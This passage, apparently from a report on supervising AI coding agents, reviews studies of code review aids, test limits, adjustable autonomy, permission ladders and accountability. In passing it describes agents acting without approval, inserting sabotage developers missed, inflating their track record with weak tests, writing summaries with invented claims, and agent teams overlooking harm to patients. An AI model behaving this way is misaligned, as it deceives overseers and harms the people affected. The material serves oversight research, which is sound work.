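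Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) report a more recent experiment, on code review itself, in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. They showed 34 people with programming experience nine small pull requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recommended accepting or rejecting each one.

| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Agreed with the AI |
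|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, with explanations attached to the code | 3.99 | 77% |

The fullest explanations produced the most trust but not the most agreement, though the difference in agreement (89% versus 77%) could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gave people more to question. But every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so by that standard each disagreement was a mistake, and the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch bad advice. A flaw in the random assignment also paired some pull requests with some conditions too often.

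*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to review comments from agents, suggests that how well an explanation works also depends on what the comment is about. For security warnings, *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes a tool that ties each step of its explanation to the path that data takes through the code. Like the line drawn on the maze, this lets a developer follow the path and check whether it holds.

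### Marking the lines that need attention

Reviewing 400 changed lines would be quicker if something marked the few that were wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to mark. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs written by Codex, at the time an OpenAI model for generating code. One program had no marks, one had marks on the code that the model had been least likely to generate, and one had marks on the code that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same program.

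| What the marks showed | Average time (limit 10 minutes) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Code the model was unlikely to generate | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Code that earlier programmers had changed | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the marks were based on earlier edits than when they were based on the model's probabilities. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. With the edit-based marks, programmers changed or removed about 65% of the marked code and 13% of the rest, so they focused on the marked parts. The model's probabilities were a poor guide because unlikely code is often fine. For example, a variable can have dozens of sensible names, which makes each one unlikely.

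This was close to a best case, since a new pull request doesn't come with six earlier corrections. Marks can also draw attention away from other faults. In one program, the only mark was on an unwanted zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass every test, but it still failed in a case the tests didn't cover.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a current version of the idea, in which an agent ranks the parts of a large change by how much they need human scrutiny. Its evaluation on 298 changes tests whether the ranking matches where reviewers were active. A good match would show that the agent can predict where reviewers look, but the faults they miss may be elsewhere.

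### Seeing what the code does

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that shows a program's runtime values beside the code and updates them after every edit. The editor's own assistant used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Seventeen people, mostly students, worked on two tasks, each with five ready-made suggestions from AI tools of the time. Eight participants had the live values, while the other nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

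Participants failed to judge the suggestions correctly six times, always without the live values. Three times they accepted a wrong program, and three times they ran out of time before they finished checking. With so few people, the difference between the groups was not significant on either task (*p* = 0.206 for both).

The wrong programs were supposed to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically. One began with a comment saying that it did so, but the code didn't. A participant who accepted it gave the comments as a key reason. Three people accepted a wrong program. One never ran it, and the other two ran it on the sample text but didn't notice that two pairs were tied.

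Running the code helps a person find a fault only if the input can reveal it and the person knows what to look for. In the study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, participants missed silent defects because they ran generic checks.

### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 308 people eight difficult factual questions from a set of 12. Each question came with a right or wrong answer that the researchers had prepared using GPT-4o. Each answer came with an explanation, three web links, both or neither.

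| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of that reduction.

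However, participants opened the links only about a quarter of the time, and the presence of links alone made them more confident even when the answer was wrong. These links also led to real, mostly accurate pages. In a pull request, the closest equivalents are links to the recorded test output and to the finance department's message about cancelled invoices. If a link leads only to another summary by the agent, the reviewer gains little from opening it.

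### Making a judgment first

People may also check more carefully if they have to think before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, which they could then change, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions.

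When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, these steps cut the share of people who followed its answer from 64% to 48%. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, though people with no AI found it 49% of the time. Accuracy across all the questions hardly changed (56% without the steps and 57% with them), so the steps must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67% based on the averages.

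As a rough estimate from these figures, if an agent is wrong one time in ten, such a step would prevent about 1.9 wrong acceptances per 100 decisions and cause about 4.5 wrong rejections. Even before counting the reviewer's time, it would be worthwhile only if accepting a fault is at least 2.4 times as bad as rejecting sound work. Choosing ingredients is very different from reviewing code, so the exact ratio means little, but the estimate suggests saving these steps for risky changes.

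Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI plans for writing tasks.

Before she opens the agent's tests, the reviewer could write down what the invoice export file should contain for one customer. This takes a few minutes and gives her an expected result that doesn't depend on the agent.

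### When the tests share the code's mistake

If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, a pass may mean only that they agree with each other. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, which lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%. To see what such a pass is worth, let *q* be the chance that a change is faulty and *d* the share of faults the tests detect. If sound changes always pass, the chance that a change is faulty after it has passed is

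$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty. If the tests detect 14% of faults, a change that passes still has an 8.7% chance of being faulty. If they detect 25%, the chance falls to 7.7%, and if they detect 80%, it falls to 2.2%.

Such a fault can be hard to see even for someone who reads the tests. Suppose the finance department asks for a total at the bottom of the export. Some customers have credit notes, which reduce what they owe. The agent assumes that the database stores credit notes as negative amounts, so its code adds everything up, but the database stores them as positive amounts with a label.

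| | The agent's test data | The real database |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 100 | 100 |
| Invoice | 50 | 50 |
| Credit note | −30 | 30, labelled "credit" |
| Total from the agent's code | 120 | 180 |
| Correct total | 120 | 120 |

The test passes, and a reviewer who does the sum in her head will agree with it. Coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, is 100%. If someone deliberately breaks the code so that it skips a document, the test fails as it should. This technique is called mutation testing. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) cites a study that found coverage and mutation scores less reliable for detecting bugs already in the code than for comparing models when the code is probably correct.

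Asking the finance department for the expected total wouldn't help either if the test still used the agent's data. The department would calculate 120 from those three amounts, and the test would pass.

The check that exposes the fault uses data and an expected answer that both come from outside the agent's work. The finance department supplies a past account, with the customer's name removed, and the balance from the customer's statement. The agent's code gives 180, but the statement shows 120. The account has to contain a credit note for the check to work, so someone should choose it deliberately. If one account in ten has a credit note, five random accounts would include at least one only 41% of the time.

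AI models can help people judge agent work by working out what results the code should produce. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote code to determine the expected results for ten real bugs, using the business requirements but not the program. Their results matched the requirements more closely than the program's behaviour. However, the researchers had worked out each requirement from the known repair, so the models had better information than most teams could give them. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that basing expected results on a written description improved fault detection in AI-generated code, but not enough to make the tests reliable without human checking.

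### An evidence bundle for a pull request

For a risky change, the reviewer could ask for five pieces of evidence. The bundle for the export total might look like this:

| Item | What the author provides | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | "The total must match the customer's statement", with a link to the finance department's request | Indirect: tests based on a written description find more faults |
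| Assumptions | "The database stores credit notes as negative amounts. Evidence: none" | Weak: developers asked for more evidence, but the software worked equally well without the list |
| Checks run | Each check, its data, its result and a link to the output | The strongest, but mostly from outside software: cheaper checking and links to sources reduced over-reliance |
| Checks not run | "No real account with a credit note" | Rests on reasoning: a reviewer can't tell from passing tests what they left out |
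| How to undo it | "One setting removes the total, but files already downloaded will stay wrong" | Rests on reasoning: it limits the loss but doesn't help anyone find the fault |

Support for listing assumptions comes from the planning experiment by Felder and colleagues. In this example, the list would still be the quickest way to find the fault, because the reviewer could look up one credit note in the database and see that its amount is positive. But the agent can only list the assumption if it notices that it has made one.

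The experiments tested these aids separately, so they can't show how well the aids would work together. They also often used simulated or older AI systems. Their findings about people probably still apply, but current agents may make mistakes that are harder to see.

A program can compile the list of checks from the agent's log, which is safer than asking the agent to summarise its own work. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) explains that the log can show which checks ran after the last edit, who wrote them, their results and whether the agent changed a check between runs. The log can only partly explain why the agent made a change, and it can't replace specialist knowledge.

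Written summaries need more care. An audit reported by *VeeReview* (2026) checked 77 generated statements that nobody had added a test, and 21 of them conflicted with the list of changed files. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) warns that an agent's summary may invent a requirement, leave out a failed alternative or overstate what the tests cover. It proposes linking each claim to its evidence and having the person who submits the work check the summary first.

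The bundle should also be short. The maze experiments suggest that reviewers will often skip the bundle if checking it takes as long as reading the code. For a new button label, the reviewer can just look at the button.

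## Changing how much an agent may decide as evidence accumulates

After a few months of audits, the accounting team knows more about its agent than it did when it chose the agent's permissions. Some of these are now too tight, and a few are probably too loose. Adjustable autonomy is the older name for changing how much a machine may decide as circumstances change. It originally meant changes within a single task, where an agent hands a decision to a person and may later take it back.

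### Who decides when nobody answers

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) grew out of an office system at the University of Southern California. In 2000, ten researchers each had a software assistant called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. An early version learned from its user's choices when to act and when to ask. If it asked and got no reply, it kept waiting, even while colleagues were waiting in the meeting room. The researchers then had Friday act alone if its user didn't answer within five minutes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

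Scerri and his co-authors concluded that the agent should plan further ahead. A transfer-of-control strategy sets out who decides first, how long to wait for them, and what happens if they don't answer. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also include a step that buys time at some cost, such as postponing the meeting. Without such a step, its expected value is

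$$EU=\int_0^\infty P(t)\,\bigl[Q(t)-W(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

Here *P*(*t*) describes how likely a decision is to come at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision made then by whoever is in control, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until then.

In the invoice example, suppose that at eight in the evening, after the developer has gone home, the agent reaches a step that would change the structure of the team's shared test database. There is a 40% chance that she will answer within half an hour, which would take her 3 minutes. Otherwise she will answer at nine the next morning, and the team will lose 60 minutes because of the delay. If the agent decides alone, there is a 10% chance that it makes a mistake that takes 300 minutes to repair. It could also carry on with a private copy of the database, which somebody would need 10 minutes to merge in the morning. The last column shows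 the same decision about the live database, where a mistake would take 6,000 minutes to repair.

| Strategy | Expected loss, test database | Expected loss, live database |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 30 min | 600 min |
| Ask, and wait however long it takes | 39 min | 39 min |
| Ask, wait half an hour, then act | 19 min | 361 min |
| Ask, wait half an hour, then use a private copy until she answers | 9 min | 9 min |

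An agent that treats half an hour of silence as permission takes a tolerable risk with the test database but a reckless one with the live database. Scerri and colleagues derive the general rule that an agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds how much better the person's decision would be than its own. Here, waiting until morning loses 60 minutes, while the developer's judgment is worth 30 minutes on the test database and 600 on the live one.

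The private copy is better than both waiting and acting, so a team should look for steps like this before arguing about time limits. Gaining time for a reply helps most when the person has a moderate chance of answering. It helps little if they are unlikely to reply even with the extra time, or if they would have replied in a minute anyway.

The improved Friday agents ran for months without repeating those serious mistakes, though the researchers had no comparison group and were testing the system on themselves. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, regardless of the result of the agent's calculation.

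### Learning from a developer's decisions

The overnight calculation depends on the 10% chance that the agent is wrong, and the team should revise that figure as it gains experience with the agent. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that adjusts how often it consults a developer by learning from her past decisions. They first surveyed 21 programmers, almost all very experienced. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

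Hedwig starts with rules that the developer writes in ordinary language. It classifies each rule as a hard constraint, such as never changing production settings, or as softer guidance, such as reusing existing code where possible, and shows the developer its interpretation before saving the rule. A separate program enforces the hard constraints, so they hold even if the language model doesn't follow them. Hedwig adds the softer guidance to the model's instructions when it is relevant to the task.

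If a proposed action breaks no hard constraint, Hedwig describes it with 13 numbers. They include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, how confident the language model is, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. A logistic model combines these features *x*ᵢ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_{13}x_{13})}}$$

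The starting weights *w*ᵢ are the designers' estimates. After each decision by the developer, the model adjusts them. In the standard form of this method, the adjustment is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta\,(y-s)\,x_i$$

where *y* is 1 if she approved and 0 if she refused, and *η* sets the size of the step. If an action scored 0.8, an approval moves the weights in proportion to 0.2, and a refusal moves them the other way in proportion to 0.8. An unexpected refusal therefore counts for four times as much as an expected approval.

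If the score is above 0.90, the action goes ahead and appears only in a summary at the end of the session. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead, but Hedwig flags it for the developer to inspect afterwards. Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the developer. The developer can see the weights and thresholds, and can withdraw trust from one area of the code without erasing the rest of the history.

The lower threshold is permissive. If the score is read as the chance that the developer would approve, an action she would refuse three times in four still goes ahead. Under the earlier rule for when to ask, a threshold of 20% makes sense only if asking a question is 80% as bad as making a mistake. That could be true of a small edit on a branch, which takes seconds to reverse, but not of deleting data. Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account, so a team would have to cover actions like deletion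 with hard constraints.

### A small test with imaginary developers

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks, with 11 code-writing operations in total. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, generated 20 past decisions for each, and trained the model on these three times. For comparison, they gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which of the 11 operations needed a check-in.

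| Imaginary developer | Agent | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made | Needless check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None needed | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig made all the needed check-ins (a recall of 1.00), while Claude Code made half (0.50). The difference was two operations in a single run. Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts didn't count as check-ins because they would have appeared regardless of the developer's preferences. For the permissive developer, Hedwig interrupted unnecessarily four times, partly because its designers wanted it to keep asking about changes to interfaces that other code depends on.

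The learned weights are also hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, the cautious developer's history moved the weight on risky kinds of change towards approval, and the permissive developer's moved it towards asking. Correlations among the features could cause this, or the paper may have reversed the sign in its description. A team should test such a model on a few actions whose right outcome is obvious before relying on it.

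Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that no real developer took part in the test. The test shows that the mechanism responds to different histories, but not that real histories contain the right information.

### When careless approvals look like earned trust

The logistic model records an approval as a 1 whether the developer checked the action or just pressed a key to dismiss the prompt. Hedwig also infers a general preference for fewer check-ins once a developer has approved at least 90% of actions. If people answered Hedwig's prompts as they answer Claude Code's, most would probably reach 90% quickly, even if they read little of what they approved.

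Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 10 are faulty, and two developers answer the same requests:

| | Careful developer | Habituated developer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests refused | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Sound requests refused | 2 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Approval rate | 89% | 98% |
| Faults let through | 1 | 8 |
| Approval rate triggers fewer check-ins | No | Yes |

The agent is equally reliable in both columns, but it gains more freedom with the developer who has stopped paying attention. It then asks her fewer questions, which gives her fewer chances to refuse an action, so her oversight decreases further.

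The evidence of habituation among people answering prompts makes this worry realistic. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. That is sensible if they had checked its work well enough to know it was reliable, but one interviewee, with three hours to deliver, said, "I'm not going to read anything".

Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant shows that approvals can be misleading. In the group that wrote standing rules, 148 actions that exceeded what the user had asked for went ahead. Users had approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically. A system that learned from those approvals would have treated them as evidence that people wanted the assistant to do more than they had asked.

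A single click can have a lasting effect even if the agent learns nothing from it. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of these choices were surely deliberate, but if a developer chose "don't ask again" in a hurry, the setting may still apply months later.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the policy states. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with inserted faults.

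### Audited outcomes as the signal

Audit results are better evidence than approvals for deciding how much authority an agent has earned. A learning system like Hedwig could use audit results with little redesign, by setting *y* to 1 when an audit finds the change sound instead of when the developer approves it.

A team might manage only 20 audits a month, though, while a developer answers hundreds of prompts. Twenty audits are too few to train 13 weights reliably, so a simple count for each kind of work would be more dependable. Audits also don't measure taste. A developer may dislike new files that work well when an existing one would do, and her refusals are the best evidence of that.

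It seems reasonable for a team to tighten an agent's permissions straight away after a refusal, which usually means that somebody read the request, but to loosen them after an approval only if an audit supports the change.

The agent must not control the evidence either. It can make a change look better by writing weak tests, or improve its record by taking easy tasks, without any intention to deceive. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling that earned authority can never exceed. An agent that can influence the evidence can then, at worst, reach the ceiling without deserving it, so the ceiling has to be low enough for the team to accept that outcome. The paper also points out that accumulated evidence doesn't expire by itself. A team therefore has to define conditions that lower an agent's authority.

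### What experienced users do

In Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, users loosened their supervision as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

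Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, being able to intervene at the right moment matters more than approving every step.

The news site The Decoder summarised the same data more sceptically: experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still interrupted only 9% of turns. Only about a third of interruptions supply missing context or corrections. If that share is the same at every level of experience, interruptions of this kind rose only from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

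These figures cannot settle either interpretation, because they compare different people at different stages. The study included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting at the time required manual approval. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore reflect people finding a setting they already wanted.

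Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A rising number of interventions therefore doesn't by itself show that people are supervising well.

The loss of individual approvals probably matters less than it appears to. People catch so few dangerous commands after dozens of prompts that experienced users may have given up little protection. Interrupting the agent is a reasonable replacement when it drifts towards a bad design over ten minutes, but a poor one when a command can delete a table in a second. Irreversible actions are therefore the more serious concern, and they need limits that stay in place even when nobody is watching.

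### A ladder for one area of code

The accounting team could give its agent authority in steps, with a stated test for each move up. Suppose the agent makes 40 changes a month to the code for invoice exports. A fault here is anything the team would have to repair after release, and a serious fault is one that shows a customer wrong amounts or someone else's data.

| Step | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence needed to move up |
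|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit on a branch after a person accepts its plan | Read and merge every change, and audit half | At most 1 fault in 46 audited changes |
| 2 | Plan and edit without asking | Check the queries and test results, merge, and audit half | At most 1 fault in 93, counting the first 46 |
| 3 | Merge changes that pass fixed checks, with a switch to turn each one off | Audit one in five | At most 1 fault in about 470 |
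| 4 | Release changes to all customers | Audit one in twenty | Nothing further |

These numbers extend the 3/*n* rule to allow for one fault. They support fault rates below about 10%, 5% and 1%, provided the audits find every fault and the changes are independent. Auditors should examine the version the agent submitted, before any reviewer corrected it. Otherwise the record would partly measure the reviewers, whom the team is about to remove from the process.

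A longer test that allows one fault gives a good agent a better chance of passing. If the team requires 60 clean audits in a row, an agent with a true fault rate of 1% fails 45% of the time. If the team commits in advance to 93 audits and allows one fault, that agent fails only 24% of the time. An agent with a fault rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing either test.

At 20 audits a month, the agent could reach step 2 in a little over two months and step 3 in less than five. Step 4 would take almost four more years, because auditing one change in five would give the team only eight results a month, and the model would change several times in that period. In practice, the agent would stay at step 3 unless the team audits far more changes or finds another way to limit the damage, such as releasing each change to a few customers first.

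Moving from step 2 to step 3 should also save more time than it loses. If the review at step 2 takes 15 minutes per change, dropping it for 40 changes a month saves 600 minutes. At a fault rate of 5%, two of those changes would be faulty. If the review would have caught one of them, the promotion lets through one extra fault a month, so it saves time overall as long as a fault loses the team less than 600 minutes. This is true of the 300-minute faults in the original export example, but not of the 1,000-minute faults in the access rules.

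Evidence of how well an agent handles exports doesn't help much in judging how it will handle access rules. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, without counting evidence from one class toward another. The accounting team would need a separate series of steps for each area, which is a good reason to keep the number of areas small.

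### Moving down, and actions that never move up

After one serious fault, the agent should return to step 1 the same day, without a meeting. The team then searches recent changes for similar faults, and the agent has to build a new record. If its fault rate is 1% and one fault in ten is serious, it will return to step 1 about once every two years, which is tolerable. If minor faults also sent it back, the agent would lose its authority about every two and a half months and need almost five months to regain it. It would spend most of its time under excessive supervision even though it was working well.

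A new model is also a reason to review an agent's level of autonomy. The team can move the agent down one level, rerun past tasks whose correct results it knows, and restore the old level once a few weeks of audits look similar to earlier ones. Rerunning old tasks is quick, but it can expose only the kinds of fault those tasks test. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, with required evidence for each. An agent would automatically lose its level if rerun tests or results from live use crossed a limit, for example after a model upgrade.

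The agent's instructions, tools and surrounding code can change too, and the evidence for its authority can become outdated. Any step above the first could lapse if the team has completed fewer than 20 audits in the past three months. This guards against a common form of neglect, in which audits stop during a busy period but the permissions they justified remain.

Some actions should always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record. For the accounting team, these might be changing who can see an invoice, deleting customer data, emailing customers, and altering the agent's own permissions or the checks it has to pass. The possible loss is too large for any record the team could realistically collect to justify the risk, and an agent that could change its own checks could also change the evidence used to decide whether to give it more authority. Similarly, Claude Code's automated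 check should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

### How HAIF sets its levels

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a similar system for any team that works with AI, not only software teams. Someone rates each task by how well defined it is, how easily people can verify the result, how bad an error would be and how well the AI has done this kind of task before. A table converts the ratings into one of four tiers, or bars AI from the task:

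| Tier | What the AI does | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person who does the work | As part of doing the work |
| 2 | Produces the work | Full review before delivery |
| 3 | Produces the work | A sample afterwards, starting at 20% |
| 4 | Works independently within set limits | Monitoring and periodic audits |

Work can move up a tier after at least three cycles at tier 1, five at tier 2 and eight at tier 3, if the error rate has stayed below a threshold and there have been no critical errors. It moves down immediately after a critical error, after two cycles above the threshold, or when the team no longer has time for the checks. Any team member can move work down without permission. Bara made promotion slow and demotion fast to counteract the pressure to delegate too much too soon.

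HAIF and the invoice ladder share that imbalance, and both limit how far high-risk work can rise. In HAIF, work with serious consequences never goes above tier 2, so a person always reviews it in full. HAIF also accounts for a shortage of reviewers, and the ladder probably should too. If the people who audit exports leave the team, the agent's authority ought to shrink even though its work hasn't changed.

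HAIF differs from the ladder mainly in counting cycles (two-week sprints in Bara's example) rather than audited changes. Five cycles with three changes each give 15 results, and even if all 15 are faultless, the team can conclude only that the fault rate is below about 18%. Five cycles with 40 faultless changes each would put the rate below 1.5%. A team following HAIF's schedule could therefore promote an agent on very different amounts of evidence, unless it also set a minimum number of checked results. Counting cycles does give slow-appearing faults time to surface, so a team could require both 93 audits and five months.

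Bara illustrates the framework with an imaginary team of six. Its AI writes unit tests at tier 3, and people check 15% of them. When the team combines its code, it finds a faulty test that was outside the sample. The team raises the sampling rate to 25% but keeps the AI at tier 3, because the fault was caught before release. This is a sensible response to a minor fault, and it shows that a team can tighten supervision without reducing an agent's authority.

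Neither HAIF nor the invoice ladder has been tested empirically. Bara describes HAIF's cycle counts and sampling rates as reasoned estimates. The ladder's arithmetic shows how much a given number of audits can establish, but not whether a team under deadline pressure would keep doing them or would demote an agent it had come to depend on.

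## Keeping someone answerable when many people and agents share the work

Permission levels determine how much an agent may do in one part of the code, but not who answers to a customer when something goes wrong. Suppose the invoice export went out with the faulty total, which adds credit notes instead of subtracting them. The product manager requested the total, a coding agent wrote the code, an AI reviewer found no problems, and a colleague approved the pull request after four minutes. At two in the morning, the on-call engineer hears from a customer whose accounts don't balance.

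Authority is the right to decide. Responsibility is the duty to see that something gets done. Accountability means answering for the result, which includes explaining it, putting it right and accepting the consequences. A developer who writes a feature by herself usually has all three, so nobody needs to distinguish them. When agents share the work, they come apart:

| Participant | Authority | Responsibility | Accountability |
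|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Decides what the export contains | Gives a clear brief and asks the finance department | For what she asked for |
| Coding agent | Settles every detail the brief leaves open | Completes the task | None |
| AI reviewer | Can block the merge | Compares the code with the acceptance criteria | None |
| Human approver | Accepts or refuses the change | Checks what the tests can't | For accepting it |
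| On-call engineer | Can switch the feature off | Limits the damage | For the response, but not for the fault |

Nobody in this table is assigned to compare the finished total with a real customer's statement. The product manager relied on the tests, and the approver relied on the AI reviewer.

An agent can't be accountable in any useful sense, since it can't compensate a customer or lose its job. People usually can't question it later, either. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that ownership, approval and later audits all assume an author who stays available, whereas an agent's session ends. A new session can read the old log and offer an explanation, but it can only reconstruct what happened because it wasn't involved.

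Developers seem to accept that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. The 11 developers interviewed for *AI in the Loop* (Brylander and Franz, 2026) described using AI to inform decisions without handing over responsibility for them. Practitioners surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) also expected people to remain accountable, and some expected to have to "review the AI review", which means the approver must judge the AI's review as well as the code.

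### Who merges agents' work

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) studied who makes the final decision in practice. They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each involved Cursor, Devin, Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI's tools. For each pull request, they identified who made the first commit (a saved change) and who merged the result.

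Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6% of those with Claude Code and OpenAI's tools. Automated accounts rarely merged pull requests with any of the five, carrying out 54 merges in total, or 0.24%. A person had already reviewed the change in 33 of these, so the automation only completed the last step. The other 21 had no recorded review, and it is unclear from the logs whether a person had set up automatic merging or an agent had acted on its own authority.

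Agents may have decided more merges by themselves than the 21 that Chung and Hassan treat as an upper limit. The researchers recognised agents by account type and name, so an agent that worked through a developer's own account would count as a person. The data are also getting old, since 94% of the pull requests date from April to September 2025. By early 2026, an automatic approval system was letting some changes through at the company that set out to double its output.

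Someone can also keep the right to merge without using it to make a decision. With OpenAI's tools, about three-quarters of pull requests were merged without a recorded review. The person who merged them may have read the code beforehand, especially if they had directed the work. Chung and Hassan acknowledge that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in these logs. Project rules probably matter too, because the difference in human approval between the two groups of tools reversed when they compared tools within the same 34 repositories.

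Other evidence suggests that many people with the authority to refuse a change don't use it well. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted malicious code. In the LeadDev survey, only 14% reported that review standards were applied consistently, so two colleagues with the same authority may use it very differently.

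### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

People often do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Psychologists who study bystanders in emergencies call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also happens among AI agents. They gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running the same Claude model. In the basic team, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which couldn't message one another.

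In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the agents knew that a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 even if it chose them perfectly. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to put first.

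With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. The models ranked differently by gap size on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

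To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that the program would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. An agent that saw a problem outside its own part of the work might ignore it or leave it to another agent. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the average sepsis gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

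That is good but not conclusive evidence for diffusion of responsibility. The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments even though it had to quote evidence. On the recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing how the teams worked:

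| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement with two models |
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder is told that it is personally responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
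| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder leads on safety and may change any file | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
| A safety lead and a safety specification together | Reliable improvement |

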